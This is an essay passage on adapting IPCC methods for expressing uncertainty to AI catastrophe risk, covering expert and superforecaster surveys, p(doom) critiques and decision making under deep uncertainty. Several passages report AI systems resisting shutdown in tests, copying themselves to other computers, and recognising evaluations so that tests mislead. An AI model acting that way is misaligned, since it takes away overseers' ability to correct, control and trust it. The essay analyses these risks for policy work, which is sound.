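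The institute then tested whether debate would close such a gap, bringing together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent, and neither group changed its estimate much. The organisers also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best short-term cruxes was expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

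The two groups' estimates were much closer for the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. They therefore disagreed mainly about how soon and how badly AI could harm humanity. Glaciologists were divided in much the same way over the West Antarctic ice sheet in the 1980s.

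Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 yet, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared shorter-term predictions with actual AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies generally overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too low.

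This is a reason to be careful with the superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe. If they expected slow progress in 2022, that may partly explain their optimism about safety. LEAP's experts put the risk at least five times higher when they assume rapid progress. But forecasters who underestimated the speed of progress may still be right about the danger at a given speed. A sceptic who now expects very capable AI by 2030 could still think that people will keep control of it.

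In September 2026 the institute also began publishing forecasts by AI models. The median forecast of four leading models put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.47 per cent by 2030, 6 per cent by 2050 and 12.3 per cent by 2100. For 2050 the individual models ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. The institute consults AI models because one matched superforecasters on its test of forecasting skill in July. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but says that researchers still need to learn how far this skill carries over to unusual ones. The chance of a catastrophe that has never happened is a very unusual question. The models have also very probably learned from the essays and surveys that human forecasters wrote, so their forecasts are not independent evidence.

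### Scenarios, disagreement and dates

LEAP uses scenarios of slow and rapid progress in the same way that sea-level projections use emissions pathways. They let a reader see how the risk changes from one scenario to another without first predicting which will occur. The IPCC gives no probabilities for its pathways. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to give them for its scenarios in LEAP's first report, but it had asked people to predict what share of the panel would later choose each scenario, and it presented the answers as the probability of the scenario itself. Readers objected, and the institute revised both the report and its announcement, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* shows.

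Disagreement between forecasters within one scenario corresponds to ambiguity. For sea level, this is the gap between the ice-sheet models and the elicited experts under the same emissions. For AI, it can be much larger than the effect of the scenario. LEAP's median for 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, while the worried group's figure in the 2023 debate was more than 160 times the sceptics'. The institute had picked those people because they disagreed, so their figures mark the ends of the range but are little guide to how many experts hold views near each end. An assessment that reported only the two scenario medians would leave out most of the uncertainty.

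Forecasts of an AI catastrophe also differ in form from forecasts of sea level. The sea can rise by any amount, so each glaciologist has a probability curve for 2100. A catastrophe by 2100 either happens or does not, so each forecaster has a single probability, and a group's forecasts span a range such as 0.12 to 20 per cent.

Asking forecasters when an event will happen produces a curve, because each forecaster's probability rises as the deadline moves from 2030 to 2050 to 2100. Several of these curves can form a probability box like the one the IPCC drew around its sea-level projections. The table shows such a box, built from four sets of median forecasts of the probability that AI kills about a tenth of humanity.

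| Source | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Box around all four | 0.01–0.47% | 0.7–6% | 2–12.3% |

The estimates in the box differ by a factor of 47 for 2030 and about six for 2100. The estimated chance reaches 5 per cent shortly before 2050 for the AI models, in 2050 for the 2022 specialists and in 2100 for the LEAP experts. For the superforecasters it stays below 5 per cent all century.

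Each row in the box is a group's median, so the box understates how widely individual estimates vary. The two expert rows also come from different panels, so the drop from 12 to 5 per cent does not show that specialists became less worried.

For smaller events, a box like this could soon be useful. The probabilities from LEAP's question about 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars rise from roughly 15 per cent in 2031 to 31 per cent in 2035 and 62 per cent in 2050, and researchers can compare them with later events. The panel already answers other questions in this way. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists gave a year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and the experts' median was 2050.

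### Are the numbers only guesses?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. They argued that forecasters of an AI catastrophe can't count past cases, as an insurer counts accidents, or calculate from an established theory, as a physicist can, so their figures express only personal belief. Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent, told CNN that anybody who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

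They are right about the informal estimates known as p(doom), the probability of doom. Those listed by Axios range from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 per cent to the computer scientist Yann LeCun's "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these people mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control that leaves everyone alive. The meaning can also change when others repeat an estimate. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 per cent, while the Forecasting Research Institute gives his estimate as 25 per cent for human extinction within a few decades.

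The date attached to an estimate can change just as easily when the estimate is repeated. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that p(doom) has no data behind it and distracts from what is really going on. The article quotes Anthropic's head of alignment science, who thinks there is a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone "within the next decade". A few lines later, the article gives the deadline as 2030.

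Estimates given only in words are no clearer. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. That could mean 1 per cent, which is LEAP's median by 2030 with rapid progress, or the roughly even odds that Nikola Jurkovic gives. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jurkovic, who works at the testing organisation METR, thinks humanity could be destroyed or disempowered by 2030 unless developers deliberately slow down. Formal surveys at least specify the event and the date, so people who give different numbers really do disagree.

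An unreliable estimate can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose a government values each life at 1 million dollars, so that 800 million deaths cost 800 trillion. A safety rule that costs 1 billion dollars and reliably prevents the catastrophe is worth adopting if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 800,000. Every estimate in the table above is higher than that, including the superforecasters' 1 in 10,000 by 2030. If the rule cost 1 trillion dollars, the threshold would rise to 1 in 800, or 0.125 per cent. LEAP's expert median for 2030 with rapid progress is eight times as high as that threshold, but its median with slow progress is below it.

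The disagreement hardly matters for cheap and effective rules, but it decides whether expensive ones are justified. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest for expensive rules, because the result depends on differences in probability that nobody can measure. It also applies to rules that work only partly. If the trillion-dollar measure removed a tenth of the risk, the probability needed to justify it would be 1.25 per cent, above every estimate for 2030 in the table.

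Ezra Karger, who helped run the 2022 tournament, gives another reason for collecting the figures. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he says that repeated forecasts show how beliefs about risks change and what people expect different policies to achieve. Central banks survey the public's inflation expectations for a similar reason, and those surveys are useful even when the public is wrong. This is a good reason to ask the same panel every year, but it does not make any single estimate more trustworthy.

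### Who answers, and who has tested them

People who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a long survey about its dangers, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Of the 826 people whose invitations they tracked, 163, or a fifth, completed the survey, and others joined by nominating themselves. The experts also rated only the risks they specialised in, where their concern may be highest. If, for example, the fifth who answered gave a risk 21.5 per cent on average and the rest would have given it 5, the average for all 826 would be about 8 per cent. Nobody knows what the others think, so the real correction could be far smaller. About half of the specialists dropped out of the 2022 tournament, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

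Unlike Cooke's method, none of these surveys weighted its experts by their scores on test questions. Saeri and colleagues point out that their panel consists of AI specialists with no record of accurate prediction, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The superforecasters' record comes from short-term geopolitical questions, and they did worst on recent AI progress. The panellists also spend less time on their answers than the ice-sheet experts, who needed six to eight hours. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives a median of 44 minutes for each of the first three surveys.

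Researchers could add test questions. For instance, LEAP's experts have forecast that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 will be 25 billion dollars with slow AI progress and 31 billion with rapid progress, compared with nearly 21 billion in 2025. In a few years, the answers to such questions could show whose ranges are too narrow, but not who is right about catastrophes, just as a good estimate of Icelandic ice is little evidence that someone is right about cliff collapse.

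Even a long forecasting record would not help much in judging very small probabilities. If a forecaster correctly gives 300 unrelated events a 1 per cent chance each, there is a 5 per cent chance that none of them happens. Telling an accurate "1 in 100" from an accurate "1 in 1,000" would therefore take hundreds of scored forecasts of rare events. That tenfold difference is as large as the one between LEAP's rapid and slow worlds for 2030.

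Some surveys avoid the problem by asking for opinions about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That is useful to a government, but it combines beliefs about the danger with views about how much danger is acceptable, so researchers who put the risk at 1 per cent and at 50 per cent could both favour slowing down.

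### What the Singapore Consensus asks for

Scientists who set research priorities for AI safety want measurements to replace some of this judgement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports the conclusions of a May 2026 meeting and describes the assessment of loss-of-control risk as still "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes, and Yoshua Bengio sat on the steering committee.

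Casper and Mindermann want researchers to measure the capability and propensity of AI systems. Capability includes evading oversight, persuading people, acquiring money or computing power, and carrying out cyberattacks. Propensity means how often and why a system uses those abilities to undermine control. These match the first two of the three conditions in the International AI Safety Report. For the third, opportunity, they consider people who deliberately release highly independent systems. They also include the gradual loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government, which that report leaves out of its chapter on loss of control.

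They recommend tracking early warning signs in tests with a stated model, surrounding software, environment, task and budget. Researchers have begun to do this for systems that resist shutdown or copy themselves to other computers. Casper and Mindermann treat the results as evidence about single components, and do not think current systems can cause a full loss of control.

Such tests can easily make a system look safer than it is. The system may be capable of worse behaviour than testers find. Some systems also recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw one of Anthropic's models do this so often that it concluded the tests could not give reliable evidence about the model's real behaviour.

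Casper and Mindermann also want AI researchers to adopt the structured risk analysis that engineers use for nuclear plants and flight control, which the two say is not yet widely used for AI. A developer would lay out how a disaster could unfold, state every assumption and argue from the evidence that the system is safe. AI researchers could use the rates at which systems resist shutdown in tests, as reactor analysts used the failure rates of pumps. They would still need expert judgement for other steps, including whether a smaller disaster would make governments act in time, the question that divided LEAP's panel.

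## Which climate methods carry over to AI, and which do not?

AI assessors could adopt the IPCC's confidence scale sooner than any of its other methods, because it does not require a probability and is based on evidence and agreement, which writers on AI already judge in ordinary prose. They would rarely use the likelihood scale, since the IPCC normally reserves it for findings with high confidence.

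### A loss-of-control warning in IPCC style

The table below splits the AI reports' warning into separate statements and rates each one as an IPCC author might. The statements roughly follow what assessors published in 2026, but the ratings are invented for illustration.

| Statement | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems available in May 2026 could not cause a full loss of control | Medium | Medium | Medium |
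| The abilities it would require are growing | Robust | High | High |
| In laboratory tests, some systems break safety instructions to avoid being shut down | Medium | High | High |
| More capable systems would do this outside tests, in ways people could not reverse | Limited | Low | Low |
| People will lose control of AI by 2050 | Limited | Low | Low (probability not well known) |

The International AI Safety Report's phrase "expert opinion varies greatly" now applies mainly to the last two rows. An expert who rejects those rows can still accept the second and third, and a minister can see where the disagreement begins. The first row is dated because its reassurance may not hold later. The low rating in the last row is no reason for reassurance either.

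Rating evidence takes time, however. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* notes that climate assessment authors find it increasingly hard to judge the quality of each study because the literature is growing fast. AI assessment authors have the same problem and much less time to write.

### Ranges, tables and storylines

The IPCC could draw four sea-level curves side by side because all four answered the same question, whereas forecasts about AI often answer different questions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed forecasts of AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In one survey of AI researchers, the median year for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Rewording a question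 without changing the definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. A probability box around such answers would mix disagreement about AI with differences between the questions.

The method works if assessors first fix the event and the date. It would still produce a wide range of estimates, because people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, as Sarma and colleagues found.

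The low-confidence row in the main sea-level table is harder to carry over to AI. Engineers can design a barrier for 1.6 metres of sea-level rise without knowing how probable it is, but regulators can't design anything for a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. A more useful table would show when AI systems might reach particular abilities, much as the IPCC's 2021 report showed when the sea would rise past particular heights.

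For example, the length of software task that an AI agent can complete would have to double about four times to go from one working day to three working weeks. The United Nations panel cites a doubling every four to seven months, and at that rate it would take 16 to 28 months. A table could list this estimate with medium confidence. The row below could give a shorter time with low confidence, in case AI speeds up its own development.

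Storylines also don't need probabilities, but researchers have fewer ways to check those about AI. A modeller can use the physics of ice to test whether an ice sheet could flow as fast as a storyline describes. An AI storyline has no equations behind it, so researchers can only test single steps, such as whether a system can copy itself to another computer. Detail can also make a storyline sound more probable than it is. If each of six steps has an even chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a 1.6 per cent chance of happening.

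Storylines are still useful for finding gaps in a plan, however likely or unlikely the events they describe. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. Nobody would know how serious the situation was, and Mengesha found that AI companies' safety policies contain no explicit trigger or response for it.

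### Scenarios and tolerance for risk

Since 2001 the IPCC has used diagrams called "burning embers" to show how risks change as the world warms. Each diagram has a coloured bar for each kind of risk, which changes from cool to hot colours as the global temperature rises. Blurred boundaries between the colours show where the authors are unsure, and each boundary has a confidence rating. The bars show how dangerous a given amount of warming would be, but not when it will happen.

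AI assessors could draw similar bars against the abilities of AI systems or the freedom people give them. LEAP's estimates for slow and rapid progress already amount to two points on such a bar. The axis would be hard to define, because no test summarises AI nearly as well as temperature summarises climate change. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

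Forecasters can also make their estimates conditional on what governments do. Sarma and colleagues observe that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still does not know whether a particular policy would change that chance. They want forecasters to ask how the odds differ under different investment or diplomatic choices, as the MIT and Queensland researchers did when they asked about pragmatic safeguards.

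Advice matched to the reader's tolerance for risk, like that in the IPCC's 2019 special report, only partly carries over to AI. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same AI forecast and act differently. But a company that tolerates a high risk of losing control of its AI endangers everyone, unlike a city that tolerates a high risk of flooding, which mostly endangers itself. Such advice is therefore more suitable for a hospital or power company deciding how to protect itself than for an AI developer.

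Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University writes in *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (Global Observatory, 2025) that countries differ in how much risk they will accept, and that those with little AI adoption have little AI risk. The second point is true of biased hiring software, but a loss of control over AI could also harm countries that use little of it.

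### Five differences between the fields

Glaciologists could argue about the speed of an Antarctic collapse because they had already settled many other questions using the physics of ice flow and the geological record. Researchers have no comparable theory of what a more capable AI system will try to do, and no past loss of control to study. This lack of theory and evidence weakens the side-by-side curves most, because three of the IPCC's four ice estimates came from physical models, while the equivalent AI estimates come from human opinion or from AI models that have learned from it.

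Some of this ignorance is temporary. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* distinguishes uncertainty that research can reduce with reasonable effort and time from uncertainty that it cannot. Testers can often find out what today's AI systems can do, but they cannot observe systems that do not yet exist.

Developers also hold much of the evidence, which weakens the confidence scale. An IPCC author who rates evidence as limited has read the published research, but an AI assessor often can't tell whether evidence doesn't exist or is private. Sarma and colleagues think the best early sign of a sudden jump in ability is how much AI is speeding up AI research. Developers are best placed to measure this, but they may be reluctant to share the figure because of competitors and regulators. A column in the confidence table showing who holds the evidence would at least make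 the problem visible.

Recruiting experts from the companies brings in some of that knowledge but creates a conflict of interest. Tony Oweke reports for the Council on Foreign Relations that four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms.

Forecasts about AI can change what happens, because developers, investors and governments respond to them in a way that ice sheets do not. A warning may lead to safeguards that prevent the disaster, and a forecast that powerful AI is near may attract money that brings it nearer. The IPCC's Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (2000) assigned no probabilities to its scenarios, despite pressure to name the most likely one, partly because societies react to forecasts in this way. The problem weakens every published probability of an AI catastrophe. It also affects scenario-based statements, because readers help to determine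 which scenario happens.

An honest statement of uncertainty may discourage cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money between them to avoid a shared disaster. When they did not know how much was needed, contributions collapsed, even among players who preferred to cooperate. An assessment that gives a very wide range could have the same effect on governments, which is a reason to publish the range together with proposed responses.

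The fourth difference is speed. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about fourfold between yearly reports, allowing for a few months of drafting, and about 4,000-fold over a seven-year IPCC cycle. The problem is worst for numbers in a main table, because people keep quoting them after they are out of date. Sarma and colleagues think even annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking many indicators in real time, as quantitative traders do.

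Faster publication usually means less checking. The UN panel can publish short briefs between its annual reports, but Oweke notes that these receive less scientific scrutiny. The IPCC may also face pressure to publish faster. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues suggest in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* that the IPCC's pace may feel obsolete once professionals are used to getting instant answers from AI agents.

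Governments have a stake in what AI assessments conclude, as they do with climate reports. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025), a study for a planned panel on antimicrobial resistance, reports that government negotiations over IPCC summaries have led to rewording and the removal of sections. In AI the interests are more concentrated. The UN panel cites estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. If every government had to approve the summary, these two would have strong reasons to remove a low-confidence warning about their own companies' products. Putting such warnings in the summary, which succeeded for sea level in 2021, would therefore be the method most at risk.

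### Acting without an agreed probability

Planners usually agree on a forecast and then choose the best plan for it, an approach known as "predict-then-act". Mengesha argues that this fails under deep uncertainty, either because the experts cannot agree and nothing happens, or because the planners trust a forecast too much and the plan fails when the future turns out differently.

In robust decision making, analysts start with a proposed plan and use a computer to test it against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions that make it fail, summarize these in a few scenarios, and then revise the plan or compare it with others. Decision-makers consider probabilities only at the end, when they choose between the remaining options. People who disagree about the odds can often agree that a plan does tolerably well in most futures. The US Bureau of Reclamation used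 the method with seven states to find water policies for the Colorado River basin.

The coastal city with the two glaciologists could use a simple version. Suppose it can strengthen its flood barrier's foundations now and raise the barrier later if the sea rises enough to require it. The costs in this example are invented.

| Plan | Cost if the sea rises less than 1.5 m | Cost if it rises more |
|---|---|---|
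| Do nothing | 0 | $10 billion |
| Build the higher barrier now | $100 million | $100 million |
| Strengthen the foundations now, raise the barrier if needed | $40 million | $110 million |

The third plan has the lowest expected cost if the chance of a rise above 1.5 metres is anywhere between 0.4 and 86 per cent, so the city no longer has to decide whether Expert B's 10 per cent is right. Expert A, who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, would still prefer to do nothing, but by A's own figures the third plan wastes only about 30 million dollars.

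The plan works only if the city raises the barrier in time. To work out when to act, planners can use adaptive pathways, a method the Dutch government uses for flood planning. They identify the threshold at which a measure stops working and count back by the time needed to put the next one in place. Suppose the barrier works until the sea has risen by 1.5 metres, and raising it takes 20 years. If the sea is rising by one centimetre a year, the city must decide when the rise reaches 1.3 metres. At two centimetres a year, it must decide at 1.1 metres.

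Sarma and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI. Governments would prepare contingency plans now and reassess their assumptions after observable events, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. Security measures would depend on what AI systems can do, and job policies on changes in the labour market.

Lead time matters as much here as it does for the barrier. Suppose a safety law takes two years to pass and enforce, and has to be in place before AI agents can complete three-week projects. If task length doubles every seven months, the government would have to start when agents can complete tasks that take about 11 hours, or about two hours if it doubles every four months. In July 2026 the UN panel expected agents to complete tasks of days or weeks "soon" if the trend continued, so a government that doesn't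 start drafting the law until agents can complete several-week projects will probably be late.

Other strategies do not rely on a trigger. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. They propose neither winning the race to advanced AI nor slowing it down.

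Adaptive plans work only if there is a warning sign and enough time to act on it. Sea level rise gives decades of notice, but an AI system that behaves well only when it recognises a test might give none. So some safeguards have to be in place beforehand, like the strengthened foundations. Mengesha expects companies to underinvest in such preparation, because everyone benefits from it but the company that slows down bears the cost. False alarms would also make the triggers less credible and create pressure to relax them.

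Lempert's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) argues that these methods could also repair the breakdown in communication between experts, decision-makers and the public. Lempert helped develop robust decision making and so has an interest in its success. The method is best known for its use in water and flood planning, where analysts have good simulations to run. To apply it to loss of control over AI, they would first have to build simulations, which would rest on the same disputed assumptions.

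### Who should write the assessments?

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget and Dennis, 2024), published before the UN panel existed, proposed dividing the work between two bodies. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, explains the proposal. The UN would bring governments together to build consensus on broad policy questions, even if that was slow. A separate organisation would use academic expertise to assess the extreme risks of powerful AI, publish more often and pass its results to the UN.

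The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report have not divided the work in this way, and neither takes on the slow work of building agreement between governments. The United Nations (2026) arranged for governments to hear the panel's findings at a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. Hearing the findings commits governments to much less than approving a report would.

Hughes and colleagues think this kind of commitment is important. They conclude from interviews and discussions with IPCC participants and researchers that those who must act on an assessment should help to produce it. Buck and colleagues similarly regard producing a politically legitimate consensus as a core function of the IPCC, one that an accurate summary of the literature cannot replace. Climate negotiators seldom question a finding that their governments have approved.

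The case against copying the IPCC is mainly about speed and political interference. According to Oweke, when governments designed the UN's AI panel, developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding it and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Because so few governments host the leading AI developers, it seems better to keep the text independent of governments, though they could still help choose the questions.

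There are models other than climate assessment. United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that the AI panel is one of many scientific consensus bodies, which vary in structure. Fournier-Tombs suggests borrowing from the famine monitoring system, which grades food insecurity on a five-level scale and can trigger help once a country passes a certain level. She also wants risk measures that stay comparable from year to year, so that governments can see whether their policies work. That will be difficult if the tests behind the measures keep becoming obsolete.

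Mengesha would add a registry of emergency plans to turn storylines into commitments. A public authority would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for what they would do in each. Companies might have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when the trigger in their own plan was met. Mengesha accepts that companies benefit from keeping their plans vague, and that without strong institutions the registry would improve coordination but not guarantee it.

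A more ambitious idea is a single panel for every risk that could destroy civilisation, including pandemics, nuclear war and AI. It could compare these risks on the same terms and report disagreements without seeking consensus. A body modelled on the IPCC might attract the hostility that climate science has faced, at a time when many voters distrust international experts. But climate policy would probably have become divisive without the IPCC too, and even opponents of climate action often accept its basic findings.

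Changing the UN AI panel's methods would be much easier than creating a new body. Plenaries of governments decide the procedures of the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, but the resolution that founded the AI panel left its rules almost entirely open. Oweke sees this as a burden, because the members have to invent their procedures while writing their first full report, due in 2027. It also means they could adopt a confidence scale for that report without asking any government.
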